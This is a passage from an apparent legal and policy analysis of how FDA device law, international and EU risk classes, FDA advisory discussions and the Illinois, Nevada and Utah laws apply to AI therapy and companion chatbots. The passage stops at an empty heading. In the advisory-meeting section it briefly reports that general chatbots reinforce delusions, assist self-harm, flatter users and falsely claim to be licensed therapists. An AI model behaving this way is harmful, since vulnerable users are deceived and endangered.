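The company replied that the feature was a wellness tool and that Congress had excluded such tools in 2016. WHOOP's *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* relies on the disclaimers that users see during setup and in the app. The company refused on August 4 to submit the feature for review and kept selling it. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told the Globe that WHOOP was "playing with fire", because a letter from the FDA usually makes a company comply. The genetic testing company 23andMe received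 a similar warning in 2013 and eventually complied.

The dispute was about which evidence should prevail when a company's claims conflict with its product's design. In *WHOOP, There It Is* (2026), medical technology consultant Blythe Karow calls the "inherent association" argument a stretch, since by the same logic a bathroom scale would be a device for diagnosing obesity. She also objects that the FDA gave no figures for how many people were misusing the feature. Both points are fair, but if design counts for nothing, a company can sell a blood pressure monitor to anyone as long as it avoids the word "hypertension." Karow also criticizes WHOOP for using the phrase "medical-grade" and for selling the feature in its most expensive subscription, alongside features that the FDA had cleared as medical.

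The FDA then changed its policy. Its January 2026 wellness guidance includes the example of a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, much like WHOOP's. The agency now considers such a product low risk if the company has validated its blood pressure values. Validation partly addresses the danger of falsely low readings. However, the guidance doesn't explain why estimating blood pressure was too risky for the policy in July but not in January.

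On June 17, 2026, the FDA closed the case. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) cites both the new guidance and changes that WHOOP had made, and applies only to the feature "as modified." The changes seem to have been small. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that WHOOP had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that it no longer appeared to classify blood pressure clinically. Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop* reports that the company described its changes as "purely visual." Karow found that WHOOP had also dropped the "medical-grade" wording. No court ruled on whether the original feature was a device.

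New wording, a redrawn dial and a more lenient policy were enough to end the case, and WHOOP went on estimating the same thing. Whether this was definitional evasion or a reasonable clarification depends on whether the first version was a device. Either way, changing a claim cost far less than running a clinical study. Karow notes that two competitors, Aktiia and Apple, instead obtained FDA clearance in 2025 for features related to blood pressure. Clearance lets them make medical claims, but a customer who only wants a number each morning may not notice the difference.

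Exemptions also affect what companies build. Under the new guidance, a wellness product may tell a user that seeing a professional might help, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. A company that wants to stay exempt has a reason to tell someone with dangerously high blood pressure less than it could. The same incentive could apply to an AI wellness coach that detects signs of severe depression. Naming the condition and recommending treatment would help the user but also make the product look more like a medical device.

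### Products with several functions

The functions of WHOOP's wristband have different legal statuses. Sleep tracking is a wellness function. The electrocardiogram feature, which looks for abnormal heart rhythms, has FDA clearance. The blood pressure feature may be a medical device, but the FDA has decided not to enforce the rules against it.

Section 520(o) deals with such mixtures by regulating each function separately. The FDA may not regulate a non-medical function as a device just because the product also has a medical one. But when the agency reviews the medical function, it may consider how the other functions affect that one. If a diabetes app combined an insulin calculator with a recipe collection, the FDA could ask whether a fault in the recipes might crash the calculator, but it could not require approval for the recipes.

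This approach would avoid one problem with companion laws, which have to include or exclude ChatGPT as a whole. The FDA could in principle regulate an assistant's use as a therapist and leave its help with geometry alone, but the two uses are hard to separate. An insulin calculator has its own screen and code, whereas a general assistant consoles people and explains geometry with the same model, sometimes in the same conversation. FDA guidance on mixed products defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so a function doesn't need its own code. Someone still has to decide which conversations fall under the medical purpose, though, and any change that makes the model a safer therapist may also change how it tutors.

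### The international risk grid

Once a product counts as a device, regulators have to decide how strictly to treat it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, published a framework for software in 2014. It sorts software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and by how much the software's output contributes to a medical decision. The categories range from I, which has the least potential impact on patients, to IV, which has the greatest.

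| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "drives" management if it guides the next step, for example by identifying which patients a doctor should see first. It "informs" management if it only supplies options or background. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or lasting disability.

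The framework classifies software by its maker's statement of what it is for, so an app's category can change while its code stays the same. Suppose three makers sell the same app, which asks patients twenty questions about mood and sleep and calculates a score. If the first says the score diagnoses major depression so that a clinic can begin treatment, the app belongs in category III, provided the condition counts as serious. If the second sells it to give doctors background on patients with mild, temporary sleep trouble, it informs the management of a non-serious condition and belongs in category I. If the third calls it a mood diary and makes no medical claim, it might not be on the grid at all.

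The framework does take some account of who uses the software. It treats a serious condition as critical if untrained people use the software without professional support, so the depression test would move to category IV if its maker sold it directly to the public. This seems right for AI therapy, which appeals to people because it involves no clinician and is dangerous in large part for the same reason.

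The FDA refers companies to this framework, but American law uses its own three classes, from class I for the lowest risk to class III for the highest. The general idea is the same, and it has an advantage over a law that covers a product either fully or not at all. A regulator can put a harmless product inside the category without imposing much on it, so the category's exact boundary matters less.

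### Rule 11 in Europe

Grading works only if it puts different products in different classes. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of ordinary class I software can certify it themselves. Software in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a national government has authorized to inspect devices.

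Under the older EU directive, most stand-alone medical software was in class I. Rule 11 of the new regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in the higher class IIa by default. It rises to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

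Very little software is left in class I, the lowest class, which covers "everything else", because most medical software supplies information for a diagnosis or treatment. EU guidance from 2019 matches category IV of the international grid to class III, category III to class IIb, and categories II and I to class IIa. The app that gives doctors background on mild sleep trouble therefore needs outside certification, just like software with much more influence on treatment. The guidance's example of class I software is an app that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive. Makers of products that moved up from class I have until the end of 2028 to comply, under certain conditions.

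The higher the class a product would fall into, the more its maker gains by keeping it out of the medical device category. European law leaves makers some room to do this because it determines a device's "intended purpose" mainly from their own materials, including the label, instructions and advertising. The EU's AI Act later used a similar concept. The preamble to the medical device regulation also helps makers of general assistants considerably, since it excludes general-purpose software from the category, even when people use it in health care, along with software for lifestyle and well-being.

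### The test applied to the three products

Of the three invented products, the coach app comes closest to being a medical device, despite its weak model. It is a device if its operator claims that it treats an anxiety disorder, but section 520(o) probably excludes it if the operator claims only that it helps people manage stress. "Wellness for anxious people" falls between those claims, so the FDA would have to look at what the app does. Breathing exercises would support the wellness label. A course of therapy that adapts to a user's panic attacks would count against it, as would evidence that the operator knew many users had a diagnosis and were using the app instead of treatment. In Europe, the therapeutic version would be at least class IIa.

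The persona app would probably escape regulation as a medical device, because its operator sells companionship and loneliness is not a disease. Claims that a character boosts self-esteem would fit the American wellness policy, provided the product was low risk. The app would become a device if the operator advertised the character as a treatment for depression, and the operator, not the developer that licensed out the model, would then be responsible. A user's growing dependence on the character would not by itself give the app a medical purpose, although dependence is one of the main harms that companion laws are meant to prevent.

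The assistant is the hardest to classify. If its developer advertised a therapy mode, the FDA would have both a medical claim and a fairly distinct function to regulate. Without one, the agency would have to infer intent from the assistant's design and from what the developer knows about its users. The regulation permits this, but evidence from unadvertised use was among the most disputed parts of the case against WHOOP, where the FDA could also cite a dedicated feature and the company's marketing. The assistant's developer could avoid both while millions of people kept using the assistant as a therapist.

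## Therapy chatbots before the US Food and Drug Administration

The Woebot app, one of the first popular therapy chatbots, shut down on June 30, 2025. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched it in 2017, and about 1.5 million people used it. Woebot's staff wrote its replies in advance, drawing on cognitive behavioral therapy (which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful habits of thought), and the software chose which one to send.

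The company had wanted FDA authorization for a version that treated postpartum depression. In 2021 the agency gave that version "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers but no permission to sell. The FDA never authorized it. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the app closed largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also mentioned that the agency had not worked out how to regulate newer language models, which could converse far more freely.

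This is a founder's account of her own company's setback, which may also have had commercial causes. But Woebot should have been an easy case for device law, because a reviewer could in principle read every sentence it might send, which nobody can do for a chatbot built on a large language model.

### The Therabot trial

The best evidence that such a chatbot can treat people comes from Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers built. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, described its development to an FDA committee, whose discussion appears in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The team first trained models on peer-support forum posts and psychotherapy transcripts, but the models gave unsafe or useless replies. The team then had experts write the training conversations by hand.

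Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Among people with depression, depression scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about weight also eased more with Therabot.

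A waiting list is a weak comparison. People given a new treatment expect to improve, unlike people told to wait, so some of the difference may come from that expectation or simply from having something to talk to. The trial was also short, its researchers had built the product, and staff watched the conversations and stepped in when necessary. No one in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the expert writing made Therabot better than the general assistant people already have.

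### The committee's imaginary device

On November 6, 2025, the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about therapy chatbots. By then, the agency had authorized fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). None used AI. Most required a prescription, and each was for a specific condition, such as insomnia.

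The committee discussed an imaginary product, a chatbot built on a large language model that doctors would prescribe to treat major depression in adults who were not in therapy. The FDA then proposed a series of changes to it:

- The maker sells it without a prescription to people who already have a diagnosis.
- It diagnoses depression itself and treats people who have never seen a clinician about it.
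- It diagnoses and treats several conditions "related to sadness".

The agency also asked how the answers would change if the patients were 21 or younger. Panel members "seemed shocked and, at times, lost for words", according to *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025). After the last change, the imaginary device talks at length with someone who feels sad, has no diagnosis and has not told a doctor. ChatGPT already does roughly the same for many people, and the main difference is that the device's maker says it is a treatment.

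The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the committee wanted a clinician to examine patients before prescribing the chatbot, since drug use or a metabolic disorder can cause psychiatric symptoms. The clinician would also agree on a plan with patients in case they got worse. The committee suggested a one-tap button for reaching human help, and was more comfortable with the chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. For versions without a clinician, members said it may be important to show in trials that the chatbot does as well as one with human involvement, and they wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality studies. They also doubted that waiting lists were a good comparison, and the use of one is the main weakness of the Therabot trial.

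The committee listed unhealthy attachment to the chatbot among the risks. The FDA can weigh such attachment as a side effect of a medical device, but attachment alone doesn't make a product a device.

### General chatbots at the meeting

The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, but several members of the public talked about them anyway. Two researchers, Agnew and Ong, presented evidence that general-purpose models could reinforce delusions and assist with self-harm, and said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Sneha Dave, who runs a group for young people with chronic illnesses, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, thought the distinction between wellness and medical products was flawed, because a vulnerable user can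 go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

Slingshot AI defended the distinction. Its app, Ash, offers help with stress and relationships as a wellness product and runs on a model built for psychology. The company's psychologist, Thomas Hull, said Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. He argued that such products were low-risk and existing FDA policy dealt with them adequately.

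The committee's summary contains no recommendation on general assistants. Its closest remark, made about children, is that the FDA needs to separate wellness from medical care to "avoid scope creep".

### What the FDA has authorized

The FDA has not authorized a generative AI device for any mental health condition. A spokesperson for its parent department told the trade publication MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices containing AI, none of which used generative AI.

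One possible exception is outside mental health. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between medical visits. A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the FDA doesn't count a device as generative when fixed rules determine the treatment. If so, the product resembles Woebot but converses better, and it suggests how a cautious company might get a therapy chatbot authorized.

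### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments on 26 questions under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Formal guidance could take years. The main guidance documents came several years after a similar 2019 paper on AI, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

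The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two axes, how independently the function acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis has four positions. In the table, the FDA's examples come from Innolitics and from Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), and the therapy examples are invented.

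| What the function does | FDA's example | What a therapy chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Calculates a risk score for heart trouble | Explains what a panic attack is |
| Gives information that directs action | Urges a patient to seek emergency care | Tells a user to stop avoiding crowded trains |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starts a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees | Proposes a diagnosis for a psychiatrist to confirm |
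| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Diagnoses depression and begins treating it |

The harm a mistake could cause can matter more than whether a function directs the user's actions. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash and advice on whether to go to the hospital for chest pain both direct what the user does, but a mistake about the chest pain could kill someone. The FDA may also rate functions for patients as more consequential than functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

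Several details seem written for chatbots. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. The FDA would assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the user what to do. It would also count unnecessary alarm as a failure, so a chatbot that sent every sad user to an emergency room would not count as safe.

### Testing a chatbot like a doctor

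No one can test every conversation a chatbot might have. The FDA points out that medical boards can't test doctors on every case either, so they examine doctors on a sample of cases and then observe them at work. It proposes a similar "competency-based" approach for devices.

A device would first undergo benchmark tests, chosen from ten areas to suit its purpose and risk. For a therapy chatbot, one obvious area is how quickly it detects danger as a conversation gets worse. Another is whether it stays within its intended role when a user manipulates it emotionally or talks to it for a long time. A chatbot that refuses too much also fails that test. Other areas cover clinical knowledge, false confidence, coercive language, and whether the device works equally well for people with different dialects or levels of literacy.

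The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five methods, from least to most demanding:

1. Run the device on records of real patients.
2. Run it alongside real care, but hide its output from the people giving the care.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial.

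Some devices could skip the fifth step. When a question has no single right answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". Another language model could do some of the grading, if it were independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer.

The FDA would test the finished product and "not the foundation model standing alone" (a foundation model is a general model that other companies build on). The model's developer may update it after the test without asking the device maker. The FDA asks how makers should handle such changes. It also suggests that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including training data and known failures in health care, which device makers could refer to in their own applications.

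### Purpose first, capability second

The FDA's paper applies only to functions that already count as medical devices, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes. It does not change the test for what counts, which still depends on intended use. Covington's lawyers complain that the FDA gives no further detail on which generative AI functions qualify, which is the most important question for many developers.

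The FDA considers capability afterwards, when it decides what evidence a maker must produce, and even then capability means skill at a particular medical task. Training compute plays no part in the tests, and a small model that reliably recognized suicidal users could do better than a far more powerful one that flattered them. This approach is much closer to licensing a therapist than to regulating frontier models.

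Even submitting a general assistant for such an exam would be difficult. One of the ten areas is whether a device stays within its scope, and people use ChatGPT because its scope has few limits. Someone would first have to specify which job the FDA was testing it for, so the exam would still depend on intended use.

The new ideas could still affect the scope test indirectly. Crowell & Moring advises companies that have treated their AI tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider, particularly if patients use the tools and the output could foreseeably direct someone's care. If the FDA comes to see directive advice as a design feature that shows a product's purpose, companies will find it harder to present a chatbot that tells people how to manage their panic attacks as educational.

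### Comments on the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with sharply differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report by a society for regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but wants clear criteria for placing a device on them. It warns that if a small difference in rating brings a much heavier burden, companies will "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The Chamber, the country's largest business lobby, is thus predicting definitional evasion by its own members. It also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and would rather test specific tasks.

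Lawyers disagree about how new the approach is. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device expert at a law firm argues that benchmarks and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that the FDA already requires, under new names. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a more basic worry about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, the states license doctors, so an FDA exam modeled on licensing may look like an intrusion. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that medical providers want AI companies to be responsible for how well these devices work, because they think the companies are best placed to evaluate them.

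The most consequential proposal may be to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers would repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which has an interest because it helps companies get devices approved, strongly favors this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product on one group of people, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had argued the opposite at the November meeting, saying that the FDA too often approves first and looks for problems later, and that a company may cite its authorization to defend itself when injured people seek compensation. Lenz doubts that much will change, since the FDA has made similar offers for other devices and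 has been reluctant to honor them.

### Treating patients before authorization

A pilot program called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) already lets a few companies skip certain requirements that normally apply before a sale and collect data on real patients through Medicare, according to Reuter (2026), in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*. The FDA chose Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, as the first participant in July 2026.

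MedTech Dive reports that another participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) also lists Cadence and SonderMind, and mentions critics who say the companies largely define their own safety limits. So the FDA has authorized no AI therapist, but it has agreed to let at least one treat patients while it gathers evidence.

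This reverses the order that Woebot faced. It may produce better evidence than a short trial, because the data come from real-world use and keep accumulating. But many people with depression get better anyway, so without a comparison group the data may not show whether the therapy helped. Monitoring also has to catch rare disasters, such as a suicide after a bad reply, and a small pilot could easily include none.

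### The cost of asking for approval

Woebot's fate suggests one objection to this system, which is that a company that says its chatbot treats depression must pay for trials and wait for the FDA, while a company whose general assistant has the same conversations has to do neither because it makes no such claim. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative AI tools as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while their makers wait for clearer rules. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. The head of a small software company made a similar point about costs to the November committee. An opinion piece in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, concludes that device status for mental health chatbots would hold back simple tools that help people.

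The usual reply is that someone who hears that a product treats depression may stop looking for other treatment, so it is reasonable to ask for proof. Authorization also lets a company advertise a treatment and doctors prescribe it, and it gives insurers more reason to pay. But these advantages shrink if customers can't tell an authorized product from a wellness app, and speakers at the November meeting said that they often can't. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association proposed a public list of cleared products to help.

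The reply justifies asking for evidence from companies that make claims, but not asking nothing of a company that has itself estimated how many of its users may be suicidal. The objection is therefore right about the incentives, but it supports stricter treatment of general assistants at least as strongly as it supports looser treatment of therapy chatbots. The FDA has so far only loosened its treatment, through the pilot and the wellness policy. To treat general assistants more strictly, it would have to use its evidence of how people actually use them, or it would need a new law. The agency plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, but that would again apply only to products that are already devices.

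### The three products under the current position

The coach app could still be sold as a wellness product, as Ash is. If its operator wanted to call it a treatment for anxiety, the app would be close to the over-the-counter chatbot that made the committee's members nervous. One advantage is that the operator runs its own copy of an open model, so no outside developer could change the model after the FDA had tested the app.

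The discussion paper changes nothing for the persona app, which is probably not a medical device. Dave's proposal to treat companions as devices would cover the app, but the FDA has not taken up the idea.

The assistant also remains outside the FDA's oversight in practice, but its model could still be examined if a company licensed it to build a depression treatment. That company would have to test the finished product, and the model's developer could choose to file information with the FDA. The same model might then have to pass demanding tests before a few thousand patients could use it by prescription, while millions of people continued to confide in the untested assistant.

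## Illinois's ban on AI therapy, with Nevada and Utah

In 2025, Nevada and Illinois applied their therapist licensing rules to software. Both states reserve therapy for licensed people, which works as a ban on AI therapy because a chatbot can't hold a license. Utah allowed therapy chatbots the same year, under conditions. All three laws can cover an app that the FDA leaves alone because the app never claims to treat a disease.

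### What Illinois prohibits

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025, as Public Act 104-0054. It forbids any person or company to offer, advertise or provide therapy to the public in the state, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence," unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health.

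The Act's ban applies to a service, regardless of who or what provides it, so the Act doesn't define "chatbot." The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) summarizes the bill as first introduced, and the main ban in that summary doesn't mention AI. The ban also applies regardless of how capable the model is. The blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* points out that the Act borrows a very broad definition of AI from the state's Human Rights Act, which might include a program made of simple if-then rules. If so, the ban would apply equally to a scripted bot like Woebot and one built on a large language model.

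The licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists and some psychiatric nurses. The list ends with a catch-all that excludes physicians, so it is unclear how the Act applies to psychiatrists.

These professionals may use AI for office work such as scheduling and billing, and for tasks behind the scenes such as keeping notes or finding referrals. They remain fully responsible for the results. A therapist who records or transcribes a session and wants AI to help with it must first explain this in writing and get the client's consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. A therapist may not let AI do any of the following:

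- Make independent therapeutic decisions.
- Communicate therapeutically with clients.
- Produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved.
- Detect emotions or mental states.

The last prohibition is surprisingly strict. It seems to bar a tool that searches session transcripts for signs of suicidal thinking, even if the therapist checks every result.

The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help or educational material. *An Illinois AI therapy ban* concludes that spiritual chatbots and AI-written peer advice remain legal. That seems doubtful, because the Act defines religious counseling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or addiction. The self-help exemption covers publicly available material that does "not purport to offer therapy,"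 whether or not a human wrote it, so app companies are most likely to rely on that exemption.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which licenses the state's therapists, can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't specify whether violations are counted per app, per user or per conversation, which would greatly affect the total fine for a product with millions of users. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a comparison published by an app maker, finds nothing in the Illinois, Nevada or Utah laws that lets users sue.

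### Whether ChatGPT offers therapy in Illinois

Suppose a woman in Chicago tells ChatGPT that she has panic attacks on the train. ChatGPT explains how to breathe through an attack and suggests riding one stop farther each day. A licensed therapist might give her the same exercise.

There is a good case that OpenAI has provided therapy. The Act bans providing therapy as well as advertising it, so the ban can apply to a company that never claims to offer it, and the advice is meant to improve her mental health. *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025) reads the ban as covering autonomous systems that make recommendations about diagnosing, treating or improving someone's mental health. ChatGPT makes such recommendations whenever a user like her asks.

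The phrase "services provided to" supports a narrower reading because it suggests that a service's purpose matters, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost any purpose. The Act's statement of purpose also refers to people "seeking therapy," and its self-help exemption depends on what a product purports to offer. The broad reading would cover far too much, including running clubs, because they improve their members' mental health.

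The Act's definition of "therapeutic communication" does not support the broad reading. The term includes offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress, which ChatGPT often does, but it covers only clinical or professional settings, and the Act uses it only to restrict licensed professionals.

The narrow reading seems better for a single answer about panic attacks. It becomes harder to defend if the assistant remembers the woman's attacks, asks about them every week and adjusts her exercises. The Act gives no guidance on when such help becomes a service provided to treat her. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, calls the law's application to ChatGPT murky. He writes that one conversation might be unlicensed medical advice, peer counseling, education and casual friendship all at once.

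IDFPR's public statements don't resolve this. In its press release *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the department's head, Mario Treto Jr., criticizes "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet," a description that fits ChatGPT better than a specialized therapy app. But a press release is not a legal interpretation, and the department does not appear to have announced a fine or order against any AI company. Newser's *Illinois Is Latest to Balk at AI Therapy 'Horror Stories'* reports that the department will investigate complaints, so the first ruling on a general assistant may depend on somebody filing a complaint.

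### Nevada and the provider's claims

Licensing laws often restrict both who may do a job and who may claim its title. In California, nobody without a license may practice psychology or claim to be a psychologist, according to *SB 903* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill much like the Illinois law. The Illinois law restricts the work, while Nevada's, which took effect a month earlier, depends largely on what is claimed.

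The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids an AI provider to state or imply that its system can provide professional mental health care or is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor, or to knowingly program the system to say so. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation.

A second test in Nevada's law concerns what the product does. A provider may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to deliver a service that would count as professional mental health care if a human delivered it. Nevada defines such care as diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illnesses and emotional or behavioral disorders. Illinois's definition also covers improving someone's mental health, so an app for ordinary stress might violate the Illinois law but not Nevada's.

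Nevada also has a self-help exception, but its wording protects advertisements and statements about self-help products more clearly than the products themselves. A company could still fail the second test if it stopped using the word "therapist" but its app still delivered a full course of treatment for panic disorder.

ChatGPT probably passes both tests. OpenAI doesn't sell it as a therapist, and it is hard to call a system that also writes software "specifically programmed" for therapy. But if OpenAI had clinicians train its model for conversations about depression, the model would look more like something programmed to provide mental health care, even though users might well be safer.

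Nevada restricts licensed therapists more than Illinois does, allowing them to use AI only for administrative tasks. It also prohibits public schools from using AI to do a counselor's mental health work. The law orders a state agency to publish advice for the public, including how to use AI when seeking help with a mental health problem, so legislators evidently expected people to keep using it for that purpose.

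### Utah's belief test and its defense for careful companies

A disclaimer is less useful in Utah, because the state's definition covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can help with a mental health condition, whatever the supplier claims. The Utah Code excludes software that only gives scripted output, such as guided meditations, or only matches people with human therapists.

A general assistant fits this definition well. ChatGPT can hold the kind of conversation a person would have with a therapist, and many reasonable people believe it can help them manage anxiety. But the legislature probably had dedicated products in mind, and the definition doesn't specify how much of a chatbot's conversation must resemble therapy.

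Most of Utah's duties would be easy for OpenAI to meet, but the advertising rules might not be. The law bars a supplier from using what a Utah user types to choose or tailor advertisements for other products. In a therapy app, this keeps companies from using people's worst moments to sell them things. If the law treated all of ChatGPT as a mental health chatbot, the rule would also stop OpenAI from showing someone ads for running shoes because they had asked about marathons.

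Utah also gives suppliers a defense if the state accuses them of unlicensed practice or unprofessional conduct. Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots* reproduces the statute. The supplier must have filed a written policy with the state, paid a fee, and followed the policy at the time of the alleged violation. Among other things, the policy must describe how the supplier:

- Involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot.
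- Tests it, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human.
- Responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm.
- Puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit.

The supplier must also keep records of the underlying models and training data. This comes closer to licensing a chatbot than anything in Illinois or Nevada, although the statute states that it does not recognize a chatbot as a licensed therapist. It is weaker than a real license because filing is voluntary, the statute doesn't require the state to approve the policy, and it's not obvious how a supplier would compare its chatbot's risks with those of ordinary therapy. The defense doesn't apply to fines under the chatbot law itself or to lawsuits by injured users.

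### Older licensing laws and the later states

Utah's defense makes sense only if a therapy chatbot might already violate ordinary licensing law. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association told the California Assembly Committee that the state's existing laws already prohibit psychotherapy delivered by AI. In 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked attorneys general and licensing boards in all 50 states to investigate chatbots that pose as mental health professionals. Pennsylvania has since sued over Character.AI's psychiatrist characters, alleging unlicensed medical practice (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). If courts accept this theory, laws like Illinois's will mostly add clarity and specific penalties.

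*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont as the next states to pass laws on mental health chatbots. The laws vary widely. Moen describes Rhode Island's as an almost word-for-word copy of Illinois's structure, and Tennessee's as one sentence about advertising. California's legislature passed its bill, SB 903, with one vote against, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

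### How companies responded

Slingshot AI, which had marketed Ash as the "first AI designed for therapy," withdrew the app from Illinois almost immediately. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that people there who tried to set up a profile saw a notice that the company had decided not to operate in the state while Illinois worked out its policies. By October the company was using the app to urge them to email their legislators about a "misguided" law that, it said, had banned Ash but left the chatbots the law was supposed to regulate "free to cause harm." In its November slides for the FDA, Slingshot AI called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app."

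Earkick, whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois but changed how it described the chatbot. According to Shastri's Associated Press report, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (2025), the company at first avoided calling the panda a therapist. It adopted the word after users wrote it in reviews, so that the app would show up in searches. In September 2025 the website still offered an "empathetic AI counselor," but the company soon changed this to a "chatbot for self care." Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called the Illinois law "very muddy" and said that the app doesn't diagnose anyone.

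This change of wording removes an obvious violation in Nevada, where "counselor" is one of the forbidden titles. It is less useful in Illinois, where a company can break the law by offering to treat or improve someone's mental health, even without diagnosing anything, so Earkick would have to argue that the panda is self-help. Users had called it a therapist before the company did, and some will presumably keep using it as one. That makes the relabeling look like an attempt to evade the law's definitions, though a law on false claims is also meant to get companies to stop making claims they can't support.

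The law removed at least one specialized product from Illinois but left ChatGPT, the most popular alternative, available. It did not target meditation apps such as Calm, according to Axios.

### The case for a ban

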